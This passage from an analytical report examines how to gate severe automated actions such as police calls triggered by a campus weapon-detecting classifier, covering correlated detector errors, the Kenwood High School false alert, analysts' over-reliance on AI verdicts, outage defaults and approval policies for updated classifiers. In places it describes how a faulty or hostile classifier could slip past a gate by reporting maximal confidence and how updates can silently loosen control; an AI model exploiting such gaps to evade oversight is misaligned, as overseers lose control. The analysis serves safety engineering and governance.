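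The campus classifier produces a score every second, so a student who holds an umbrella horizontally for ten seconds could prompt ten requests for a police call. A gate that took a new, noisy reading for each request could refuse nine times and permit the tenth. The gate should use its own evidence to decide once which of the four actions the event allows, and give every repeated request the same answer. If new evidence justifies a second ruling, the engineers must count both rulings in the gate's error rate.

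Wan and colleagues also warn against skipping the check when the learned part reports high confidence. A faulty or hostile classifier could then get any action approved by reporting the highest confidence. The campus's fast route for scores of 5 or more would have this flaw if it skipped the authorization as well as the five-second wait. The classifier can safely choose among actions that the gate has already permitted, because its choice can only narrow the set.

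The guarantee is hard to provide because it has to hold for the worst possible classifier, including one that requests a police call for every event. To promise a false-positive rate of 0.01% whatever its engineers did to the classifier, the university would need a gate that refused 99.99% of harmless events on its own evidence. A gate that refused 99% would still be useful, but it could only guarantee no more than ten false police calls a day.

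### Situations that look alike

Some pairs of situations require opposite decisions but give the gate almost the same evidence. Wan and colleagues prove that for any such pair,

P(wrongly permits) + P(wrongly refuses) + δ ≥ 1

where δ measures how different the gate's evidence is in the two situations, from 0 if it is identical to 1 if it never overlaps.

Suppose a gate authorizes police calls using only the doorway metal detector's readings, and a student may be carrying either a rifle or a steel replica for a play. If both objects give the same readings, δ is 0, and a gate that permits 90% of the calls for rifles must also permit at least 90% of the calls for replicas. If the readings differ somewhat and δ is 0.3, it must permit at least 60% of the calls for replicas. No choice of threshold or software can lower these minimums, and more readings help only if some of them differ between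 the two objects.

The university can still avoid the choice. It could rule out one of the situations in advance, for example by requiring the drama department to move its replicas in locked cases. It could also choose a response that is acceptable in both situations, such as locking the doors and sending a guard to look. A guard could also get a different kind of evidence by asking the student what is in the bag.

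If none of these is possible, the gate in Wan and colleagues' design switches to the backup. An aircraft often has a suitable backup, such as levelling its wings and climbing. The campus has no equivalent for a suspected gunman, because doing nothing could also lead to deaths.

### Two detectors and shared causes

Requiring a second detector to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. If two detectors each have a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, both will flag 0.01% of harmless events (1% × 1%). That equals the rate the university accepted for police calls.

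The pair could also catch more attacks than the camera classifier alone at the same 0.01% false-positive rate. At its guard threshold, the classifier catches 95% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%. If the metal detector did equally well and its misses were also independent, both would flag about 90% of attacks. To reach a 0.01% false-positive rate alone, the classifier needs a much higher threshold, at which it catches only 60% of attacks.

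But detectors often make mistakes for the same reason. Let f be each detector's false-positive rate and c the share of its false alarms that come from a cause common to both. The shared false alarms always coincide, while the others coincide only by chance, so the joint rate is approximately

c × f + ((1 − c) × f)²

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Both flag a harmless event | False police calls on the campus |
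|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |
| A tenth | 0.11% | About 1 a day |
| Half | 0.50% | 5 a day |
| All | 1% | 10 a day |

If only a tenth of the false alarms share a cause, both detectors will raise a false alarm together eleven times as often as the engineers would calculate by multiplying the two rates. Nearly all of these joint false alarms come from the shared cause, so making either detector slightly better at handling other causes would hardly help.

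On the campus, a second camera would have the same light and the same view of the umbrella as the first. A second classifier could have been trained on the same mislabelled clips. An umbrella with a long steel shaft could set off both the classifier and the metal detector, so even those two are not fully independent. The engineers therefore need to run the same harmless events past both detectors and count how often both raise an alarm. In 100,000 events, they should find about 10 joint false alarms if the errors are independent and about 108 if a tenth of the errors share a cause.

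A second detector also does not stop the classifier's scores from shifting. The half-point update raises the camera's false-positive rate at the guard threshold from 1% to 3.4%. If the two detectors' errors are independent, their joint false-positive rate rises from 0.01% to 0.034%, a smaller increase than the sixfold rise with the camera alone. If the supplier updates both detectors on the same night and both shift by half a point, the joint rate rises more than elevenfold. The university should update them at different times and measure the joint rate after each update.

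Safety engineers take care to avoid common causes of failure. The Boeing 777's flight control system has three parallel channels, each with processors from three different manufacturers. As *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* explains, Canadian nuclear regulations require power plants to separate their safety systems completely from their control systems. The regulations also require plants to isolate the safety systems from one another as far as possible.

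The US military looks for agreement between two kinds of sensor before it treats a missile warning as real. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars then detect the missile in flight. In November 1979, screens at several American command centres showed a large Soviet attack because test data had entered the live warning system. The screens matched because they all relied on the same faulty information. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles.

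### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

A human authorizer can make the right decision and the severe action can still go ahead. This happened on 20 October 2025 at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, where a system made by the company Omnilert searches camera images for guns. As Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains, trained safety staff review each alert and either validate or cancel it, and they notify the police only if they validate it. Other staff receive the alerts "for awareness purposes". The school system gives this timeline:

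| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department facilitator review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

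The student told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. He said they found only a bag of Doritos.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that 15 people received the alert, ten of them in the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of its report. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The investigators noted that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the cancellation, which came as a separate text. The principal noticed the cancellation only after hearing that the police had cleared the school grounds.

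Within two minutes, the reviewers had correctly refused to authorize a police response. But their refusal was only a message, so it didn't stop anyone else who had the alert from calling the police. Wan and colleagues rule out this kind of bypass in their proof by assuming that a single gate controls the only route to the action. A school can't meet that assumption, because anyone with a phone can call the police.

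The review prevented most false police calls. According to the inspector general, fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police, so an alert that nobody had reviewed was very weak evidence of a gun. But the first officer received this one as a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which sounds like something a witness saw.

On the university campus, if people who received copies of the guard alerts called the police about even one false alert in 200, the false-positive rate for police calls would rise by half.

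Accounts differ on what the detector responded to. A company spokesperson said that lighting and other image problems made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general's report instead attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand. The report also found that the software "did not show any bias", which the student's grandfather disputes. The student is Black. The Baltimore Banner explains that the software does not consider race, but a detector can raise more false alarms for one group without using race as an input. Finding out whether this one does would require comparing its false-positive rates across groups.

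Four students who were there sued in November 2026. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag for gun* (2026) reports that the defendants include the school district, the police department and Omnilert. Griffith's *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for gun* (2026) quotes the students' claim that officials used the system with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The timeline suggests that a protocol existed but did not control everyone who could act on an alert.

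The students' lawyers, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, allege on their case page, *Omnilert*, that human reviewers at Omnilert had earlier missed the error and forwarded the alert to the school. If so, one set of reviewers passed the alert and another cancelled it within two minutes. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

### Making a refusal effective

The school system responded mainly with training and reminders, and told administrators to contact the safety office directly if they had concerns. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. With fewer recipients, fewer people could bypass the review, but training works only if people remember it when they believe an armed attack is happening.

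The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law makes a stronger proposal. The system would automatically record cancellations in the police dispatch system, and dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending officers. Dispatchers would also tell the officers when a call began with an AI alert. This could have stopped the response at Kenwood even though the principal had not seen the cancellation.

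The dispatcher's check should apply only to reports that rely on the alert. A principal who looks out the window and sees a gun has new evidence, and a cancelled alert should not delay that call. The dispatcher could ask whether the caller has seen the weapon in person or only in the alert.

### How people respond to an AI's verdict

Whether a reviewer adds independent evidence also depends on how much the AI's verdict influences them. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested this with 167 professional security analysts, who each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Of these analysts, 56 saw an AI agent's verdicts and explanations, while a control group of 52 worked without the agent. The rest saw the emails in an order based on the agent's verdicts but did not know about the agent.

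The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono, who works at Microsoft, created some by reversing its verdicts and writing plausible explanations for them. The results for the two main groups were:

| Email | With the agent's verdict | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, but the agent called it safe | 46% missed it | 17% missed it |
| Harmless, but the agent called it malicious | 54% called it malicious | 48% called it malicious |
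| Malicious, and the agent said so | 88% called it malicious | 82% called it malicious |

A wrong "not malicious" verdict from the agent made analysts almost three times as likely to miss an attack, even though Bono had told them that about 5% of its "not malicious" verdicts were wrong. The agent's false alarms had no statistically significant effect, and Bono concludes that analysts did not accept its malicious verdicts without question. That conclusion is uncertain because each analyst saw only one false alarm, and with groups of this size the true effect could be an increase of up to about 25 percentage points.

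Analysts approved about half of the false alarms with or without the agent's verdict, which is a more worrying result for authorizing severe actions. If campus guards did no better, they would approve 54 of the 100 false police calls over 1,000 days and about 5 of the 6 correct ones, raising precision only from 6% to 9%. The reviewers in Baltimore County evidently filtered out far more false alarms, since they cancelled nearly every alert. Judging whether a hand holds a gun may be easier than judging an email, so a university has to test its own guards with recorded clips.

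People do overrule AI in practice. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working security centre. The assistant and the analysts reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets, all of which the assistant had drafted as "malicious" and the analyst closed as benign. Only one was a clear error by the assistant, which had treated malware mentioned in an alert's reference notes as if it had been found on the computer in question. These cases show that analysts were paying attention, but counting disagreements doesn't measure how often both were wrong.

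The guard should therefore watch the live video and record an answer before seeing the classifier's score or the metal detector's result. If the metal detector finds nothing and the guard's screen shows "no weapon" first, the guard may dismiss a real rifle in the video, as Bono's analysts dismissed real attacks. Recording the answer first also lets the system combine answers that are closer to independent.

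### Choosing the default

Separate authorization always has a downside when the threat is real. Suppose an authorizer stops 90 of the campus's 100 false police calls over 1,000 days but also blocks 10% of the six correct ones. It prevents 150 false calls for each correct call it blocks, so it is worthwhile only if the university considers blocking a correct call less than 150 times as bad as making a false one.

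The designers also have to choose what happens when the authorizer gives no answer, for example because the metal detector is broken or no guard is at the desk. Doing nothing can be dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which it would probably have been fatal. A student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The pilot did not respond to the cockpit warnings or to an instructor shouting over the radio. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

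That system could not have saved the pilot if it had needed his approval. It could be allowed to act without approval because an unnecessary pull-up does little harm, while failing to pull up in time is usually fatal. Deciding whether to call the police is harder because either calling or not calling can lead to a death.

If the system permits calls while the authorizer is out of service, the campus relies on the classifier alone again. By the earlier calculation, that is the better default only if missing a correct call is at least 17 times as bad as making a false one. If the university added the authorizer because it no longer accepted that ratio, it should block calls during an outage and send a guard instead.

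Permitting calls by default creates another risk. The university might have lowered the camera's police threshold to 2.33, relying on the metal detector to remove most of the false alarms. If the metal detector then failed and the system permitted every call, the police would receive ten false calls a day. The camera threshold should therefore go back to 3.72 during an outage.

An attacker could exploit either default for a broken detector. An armed intruder would have a reason to cut the detector's cable first if an outage blocks police calls, and so would someone who wants armed officers sent to an innocent student if an outage permits them. The system should treat an unexplained outage as a fault that needs a guard's attention, and it can lock the doors in the meantime if the classifier's score is high enough.

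The default for handling calls when the authorizer is unavailable is also part of the trigger, so changing it can lower the bar for police calls without any change to the classifier. Suppose the authorizer stops 90% of false calls but is out of service 5% of the time. The system then makes about 10 false calls in 1,000 days if it refuses calls during outages, and about 15 if it permits them. A technician who switched the default to keep the system running during repairs would silently raise the rate of false calls by half.

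## Approving and certifying classifiers that keep changing

Guards who authorize police calls judge one event at a time, so they can miss a change that affects every event. Suppose guards review every automatic police call on the campus and stop 90% of the false ones. Over 1,000 days, the original classifier requests 100 false calls, and the guards let 10 through. After the half-point update, the classifier requests 643 false calls over the same period, and the guards still stop 90% but let 64 through. Someone who checked their decisions one by one might find nothing wrong.

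To prevent the increase, somebody has to approve the update as well as the calls. A guard deciding on a call sees one person on a screen and has a few seconds to answer. Whoever decides on an update can compare how often the old and new classifiers would call the police for the same harmless events before the update affects anyone. The university could safely skip approving updates only if it had a gate, like those used in runtime assurance, that kept false calls acceptably rare whatever the classifier did.

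### How small increases add up

Suppose the false-positive rate for guard alerts starts at 1%, and the university lets its engineers release any update that raises it by at most 0.2 percentage points. If they compare each version with the one before it, the first update may bring the rate to 1.2%, the second to 1.4% and the tenth to 3%. Guards would then get 30 false alerts a day instead of 10, although every update passed. If the engineers compare each version with the original, the limit stays at 1.2% however many updates they release.

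A limit set as a percentage of the last rate grows even faster. If each update could raise the rate of false police calls by a quarter, ten updates could multiply it by about 9.3 (1.25¹⁰), and the police would then get a false call almost every day.

Such an increase is not silent if the security board saw the new rate before signing each update. But a board that approved only the rule about 0.2 points may never have considered a rate of 3%. In that case, even though the engineers followed the rule exactly, nobody with authority would have approved 30 false alerts a day.

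Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. They often test whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If they compare each new drug with the last one that passed, the standard can drop a little each time.

### Six approval policies

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) applied this idea to classifiers that keep learning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had just proposed letting companies get an update procedure approved in advance and then follow it without seeking further approval. The proposal did not specify the procedure, so Feng and colleagues simulated several candidates.

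They judged each version by its true-positive rate and by its specificity, which is the share of harmless inputs it correctly leaves alone. A new version was acceptable compared with an older one if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on either. They compared six policies:

| Policy | When it approves a new version |
|---|---|
| Blind | Always |
| Reset | When a test shows it is acceptable compared with the latest approved version |
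| Baseline | When a test shows it is acceptable compared with the original version |
| BAC (bad approval count) | When it is acceptable compared with every version approved so far, under a limit on the expected number of bad approvals |
| BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) | When it passes the same comparisons, under a limit on bad approvals relative to proven improvements |
| Fixed | Never |

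In one simulation, the developer kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each version was acceptable compared with the one before. But every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so twenty updates could lower each by 12.5 points. Reset consistently allowed this decline. BAC and BABR limited it because they also compared each proposal with older versions.

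Such a decline can happen without bad intentions. Feng and colleagues mention developers who simplify a model to make it cheaper, or who repeatedly fit it too closely to its training data. They also warn that manufacturers have sometimes changed products for commercial reasons, such as making it harder for competitors to compare their own products with them.

In another simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Here Baseline had the worst results and behaved much like Blind. After fifteen rounds of improvement, a new version could be far worse than the current one and still be acceptable compared with the original. Reset had the best average performance because its tests were less strict than those of BAC and BABR, so it approved improvements more readily.

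The campus should therefore compare each update's false-positive rate for police calls with the rate the board accepted, because the board decided how many mistaken calls are tolerable. It should compare the update's detection rate with that of the best version so far. If a year of retraining had raised detection from 60% to 75% at the same false-positive rate, an update that brought it back to 60% would pass a comparison with the original classifier, even though the university would lose the 15-point gain.

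A version should count as the best so far only if a test has shown it to be better, since some versions look good by luck. If the true rate of false police calls is 0.01%, the expected number among 100,000 harmless events is ten, but about one version in fifteen will have five or fewer. A university that treated the lowest measured rate as its new standard would soon be rejecting good updates.

### Limiting the number of bad approvals

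Even if every version is compared with a fixed standard, a bad one can be approved because each test has a chance of being wrong. If an unacceptable update has a 5% chance of passing and the engineers propose twenty such updates, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The risk is greater for software because a company can propose a new version every month or even every day, which no drug company could do.

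BAC handles this with a budget. Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. The policy then requires that

expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds ≤ 0.2

Each proposal uses part of the budget, and the policy recovers that part when the proposal leaves the window. If the engineers propose one update per round and divide the budget equally, the policy tests each update at an error rate of about 1.3% instead of 5%. In the long run, it would approve at most about one bad update in every 75 rounds, or about one every six years if the updates are monthly.

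The window has to be finite because a single budget for the system's whole life would eventually nearly run out, and the policy could then approve hardly any more updates, even good ones.

BABR gives developers more room if they have a record of success. A version becomes a benchmark when a test shows that it is better than the previous benchmark. The policy then limits

expected bad approvals / expected (1 + number of new benchmarks) ≤ 0.2

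with a similar limit on wrongly chosen benchmarks. Four real improvements within the window would allow one expected bad approval. The formula counts benchmarks instead of approvals because a developer could otherwise collect approvals by switching back and forth between two nearly equal versions.

Feng and colleagues suggest BABR when the aim is improvement on average and occasional drops in performance are tolerable. It may suit the campus log or the guard alerts. BAC is the better choice for police calls, because if a bad update leads armed officers to confront a student, other good updates do not make up for the harm to that student.

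### A margin that suits rare actions

The half-point update would meet Feng and colleagues' definition of an acceptable change. It improves detection from 60% to 77% and lowers specificity from 99.99% to 99.936%. That loss of 0.054 percentage points is about a hundredth of the 5 points the definition allows. A classifier that lost all 5 points would still meet the definition, but the campus would then make 50 false police calls a day.

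This problem comes from the choice of margin, since the approval policies work with any margin. Feng and colleagues chose 5 points for simulated medical classifiers and note that the margin could depend on the version used for comparison. For an action that should follow only one harmless event in 10,000, the margin should be a proportion of the accepted rate. For example, the university could reject any version whose rate of false police calls is more than 1.25 times the rate the board accepted, although checking that limit accurately requires 21 months of events.

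It should also insist that a gain in detection cannot pay for extra false alarms unless the board agrees.

### Updates that pass only the test

Feng and colleagues use only data collected after a version has been proposed. This would be hard for the campus, because ten false police calls take a hundred days to accumulate. It would be tempted to reuse the same stored events for every approval.

Suppose the university approves an update if no more than 12 of 100,000 stored harmless events reach the police threshold. A version with twice the accepted false-positive rate of 0.01% would put about 20 events above the threshold on average, and would pass by luck about 4% of the time. If the engineers tried ten such versions and the results were independent, at least one would pass about a third of the time. The test would be worthless if the engineers had also used those events to set the threshold,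 because the false-positive rate on them would then be 0.01% whatever the version's true rate. The approval events therefore have to be separate from the calibration set, and the university should record how many versions the engineers tried.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) tests several approval methods on software that AI models keep rewriting. The software makes statistical decisions about datasets, and its error rate is supposed to stay at or below 5%. The researchers ran each method twenty times. At least one version exceeded the limit in every run with no validation, and in every run where a new version only had to pass a test of improvement.

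A fixed benchmark of stored datasets did better. It stopped the bad updates that failed on its datasets, but in 20% of runs it still let through a version above the limit. A stored collection of umbrella clips would have the same weakness on the campus, because it can only reveal mistakes about objects someone thought to include.

Continual validation was the most reliable method. In a repeat of the experiment with open-weight AI models, it kept every released version within the limit. But with 100,000 datasets for each scenario, it rejected 17 valid updates and had only 74% of an ideal method's power to detect real effects. Five times as much data raised that figure to 82%. In 690 scenarios outside the validation set, the error rate reached 5.8%, slightly above the limit, so even a careful approval applies mainly to situations like those in the test.

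### When the population changes

BAC and BABR keep their guarantees only if the people and events stay roughly the same. In the milder of two kinds of change described by Feng and colleagues, error rates shift, but a version that was acceptable compared with another remains acceptable. Their ordinary tests then make too many mistakes, so Feng and colleagues suggest testing each period separately and combining the results.

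Approval is harder when the population keeps changing in ways that affect which version is better. For example, a campus classifier trained on clips from the drama festival might make fewer false calls during the festival and more during exams. An approval that looks bad one month may look very good the next, so past data are a poor guide, and even defining a mistaken approval becomes difficult. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the comparisons between versions are reasonably stable before relying on either policy.

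The university could run the old and new versions of the classifier on events from several earlier terms, including at least one festival. If the new version is better in some terms and worse in others, the board should see the results for each term, because the average would depend on how many festival events the engineers happened to store.

### Plans for changing medical devices

The FDA has since developed its 2019 proposal into guidance for AI-enabled medical devices. According to *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company's plan should describe the changes it intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, validate and install them, and their expected impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The company can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

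The guidance covers both automatic and manual updates. A change outside the plan needs a new submission if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

Whether this would prevent a silent lowering of the bar depends on the tests in the plan. If a company's plan allowed monthly retraining as long as AUROC did not fall, an update like the campus's half-point shift would pass, and the company would have no reason to tell the FDA that false alarms had risen sixfold. If the plan instead set a maximum false-positive rate at the threshold in use, the same update would fail, and the company could not install it under the plan.

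The FDA makes the important decision when it reviews the plan, possibly years before an update that causes trouble. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers should check whether the plan states which earlier versions each update must match, limits the total number of mistaken approvals, and uses new data. If the plan compares each version only with the one before it, performance could decline steadily with the FDA's approval.

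### Retesting weapons after a change

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, has a broader testing rule. After a weapon's initial operational tests, "any further changes to the system" must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The department must also monitor whether changes in the weapon's design or surroundings call for more tests. A new population of harmless objects could therefore lead to retesting even if nobody had updated the weapon.

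The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) interprets the directive as requiring new tests after any change to a system's operating state, for example through machine learning. The directive itself does not mention machine learning, and it defines an operating state only as a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status.

That definition might not cover a retrained classifier. A weapon could have the same states as before, such as searching, tracking and firing, but move from tracking to firing on weaker evidence. The rule about "any further changes" is a firmer basis for retesting, because it applies whether or not the update creates a new state.

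The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. A modified version needs another senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, so that it falls outside the scope of the earlier review.

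An engineer could argue that a sixfold rise in false alarms isn't a substantial difference, because the weapon still uses the same type of neural network for the same mission. A reviewer could reply that officials had approved a weapon that fired by mistake much less often. The directive requires failures to be reduced to "acceptable levels" but gives no number and no method for deciding when a change in the error rate is substantial. This disagreement would be much easier to settle if every approval recorded an accepted false-positive rate.

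The directive sensibly uses what the senior officials approved as the standard for comparison. If reviewers strictly compare each version with the approved one, a series of small changes cannot move the limit along with the weapon. But an engineer who checks only what has changed since last month could overlook the total change.

Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are among those that need no senior review, but the testing rules still apply to them. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

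### The ordered revision

The US government may have changed these rules in 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described the update as still pending in late July. This analysis uses the 2023 text because it is not publicly clear whether the department met the deadline.

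The memorandum could lead to a looser or a stricter revision. It orders the military to adopt AI faster and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for rigorous testing and for systems that people can control. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the department would reduce them if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force.

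One clause of the memorandum is directly relevant to silent lowering. It requires the military to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that installed a retrained classifier without approval could violate such a contract even if it left every threshold unchanged. The clause does not cover updates by the military's own engineers, and the parties to a contract would still have to agree on what "materially" means.

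The Congressional Research Service reports that the defense secretary must tell the defense committees within 30 days about any change to the directive and explain the reasons. Congress must also be told about waivers and given an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. None of these notices is specifically about updates to a weapon's classifier, so the committees could learn about a change in the directive's wording long before they learned that a weapon had begun to fire on weaker evidence.

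### The Coons–Reed bill

In June 2026, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would put much of the directive into law. A senior official would have to verify an autonomous weapon before prototyping or formal development and again before fielding. The bill would also require appropriate testing for later changes, in almost the same words as the directive.

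Each verification would last three years, and a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon would count as verified too. The three-year limit is useful because it forces somebody to review the whole system again even if no single update seemed important. But a classifier that learns can change a lot in three years. If the military retrained it monthly and each update raised the false-positive rate by 5%, the rate would be 5.8 times as high by the time the verification expired.

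Much would depend on how officials applied the rule about similar variants. If they compared each new version with the weapon an official had verified, the 36th version would probably fail. If they accepted a version because it resembled another accepted variant, the changes could add up as they did under Reset. The bill's wording favours the stricter reading because it refers to systems verified through the formal review, but it doesn't define "substantially similar".

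The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included language largely following this bill in its draft of the annual defense bill for 2027. The committee's text would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help reveal a gradual rise in mistakes that no single unit would notice.

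The draft would rely on the department's operational testing office to check that these systems work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two thirds. Even a strict retesting rule achieves little if too few people can run the tests.

### The European Union and aviation

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The umbrella problem, in which false alarms become training labels, is an example of this risk.

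Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a learning system and its performance do not count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's change control plans. A developer could plan for monthly retraining, but an unforeseen sixfold rise in false alarms would fall outside that plan. If the rise meant that the system no longer met the Act's requirements, it would need a new assessment.

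Developers carry out this assessment themselves for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, so an update can be reassessed without an outsider approving it. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

Aviation regulators have taken a more cautious approach to learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that stop learning before approval, but not those that keep learning in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also separates AI that has finished learning from AI that is still learning, because they need different kinds of safety assurance.

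Engineers can still retrain a frozen model on the ground. An aircraft's software is part of its approved design, so a retrained model is a design change that needs approval before it flies, although minor changes go through a simpler process. An update that left the threshold alone would still need approval, but someone would have to measure the retrained model's false alarms to know that the change wasn't minor.

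The rules would treat an update that kept the threshold number but multiplied severe false alarms as follows:

| Rules | Is new approval necessary? |
|---|---|
| US medical devices | Not if the update passes the tests in the approved plan |
| US weapons directive (2023) | Testing is necessary, but senior approval only if the weapon "substantially" differs |
| Coons–Reed bill | Testing is necessary, but new verification only after three years or if the weapon is no longer similar enough |
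| EU high-risk systems | A new assessment is necessary if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |
| Aircraft | Yes, as a design change, with a simpler process for minor changes |

All of these rules could catch the update, but most depend on someone measuring false alarms at the threshold in use and deciding that the increase matters. None would protect a US university that buys a camera system. The university would have to write its own rule into the contract, for example that the supplier may not install an update for police calls until the university has seen and agreed to the new false-positive rate.

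### The cost of waiting

Approval takes time, and attackers can exploit the old classifier in the meantime. Besides retesting, the weapons directive therefore requires tests to confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", partly so that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour.

The university can estimate when approval is worth the delay. Suppose nine out of ten updates are good and raise detection from 60% to 75% without adding false alarms. The tenth resembles the half-point update and adds 0.54 false police calls a day until the CUSUM chart shows the problem after about twelve days. Without approval, each update adds an average of 0.1 × 12 × 0.54, or about 0.65, false calls. A review that catches every bad update would prevent these calls.

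There is one attack every hundred days. A delay of D days to a good update therefore means an average of D/100 × 0.15 additional missed attacks, and nine out of ten updates are good:

| Length of review | Attacks missed per update because of the delay | False calls prevented for each attack missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.00135 | About 480 |
| 7 days | 0.0095 | About 69 |
| 30 days | 0.0405 | About 16 |

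A one-day review is worthwhile unless missing an attack is more than 480 times as bad as a false call. A thirty-day review is harder to defend. By the cost rule, the original police threshold made sense only if missing an attack was at least 17 times as bad as a false call. A university that accepted that ratio would lose slightly more from a thirty-day delay than it gained.

The result depends on how quickly the university would otherwise find a bad update. It can find the half-point shift in the log on the first day, which would reduce the harm from skipping approval to about a twelfth. The review matters most for changes the log would not show, such as one that affects only the highest scores.

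A new method of attack also changes the calculation. If the old classifier missed it completely and the new one caught 60%, each day of delay would do four times as much harm as in the table for as long as attackers used that method. This is the strongest argument for a fast route, but engineers will make it for every update if it lets them avoid a review.

### Making approval faster

During the review, the university can keep the old classifier for police calls and use the new one, with its thresholds reset, for everything else.

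Most of the review can also happen on the day the engineers finish the update. They run the stored events through both versions and keep only those where just one version would call the police. At the old threshold, the half-point update would add about 54 harmless events to the 10 that the original classifier got wrong. A person could watch the 54 ten-second clips in nine minutes and would see that nearly all the new calls were for umbrellas and tripods.

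The board could authorize the engineers to release routine updates without a board meeting if the new version passes on separate test events, keeps every action within its accepted false-positive rate, and catches at least as many staged attacks as the best earlier version. Any exception would go to the board with its consequences stated in plain language. The board is much less likely to approve a harmful change by accident if it reads that false police calls will rise from about 37 to 235 a year than if it sees a table showing that AUROC is still 0.9975.

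Because of faults like Tesla's, the campus should require approval for any change that could affect the number of police calls, not just retraining. That includes a new camera, a different default during outages or a connection that forwards guard alerts to the police. The engineers should also test the complete system on the campus's own equipment.

Rolling back the classifier should be easier than updating it. The university could approve in advance a return to the last accepted version, with its threshold and other settings, so that the person on duty could act on a warning without waiting for the board. Restoring the classifier without its old threshold would be another unapproved change. If the engineers had raised the threshold to 4.22 for the new version and left it there, the old classifier would catch only about 40% of attacks.
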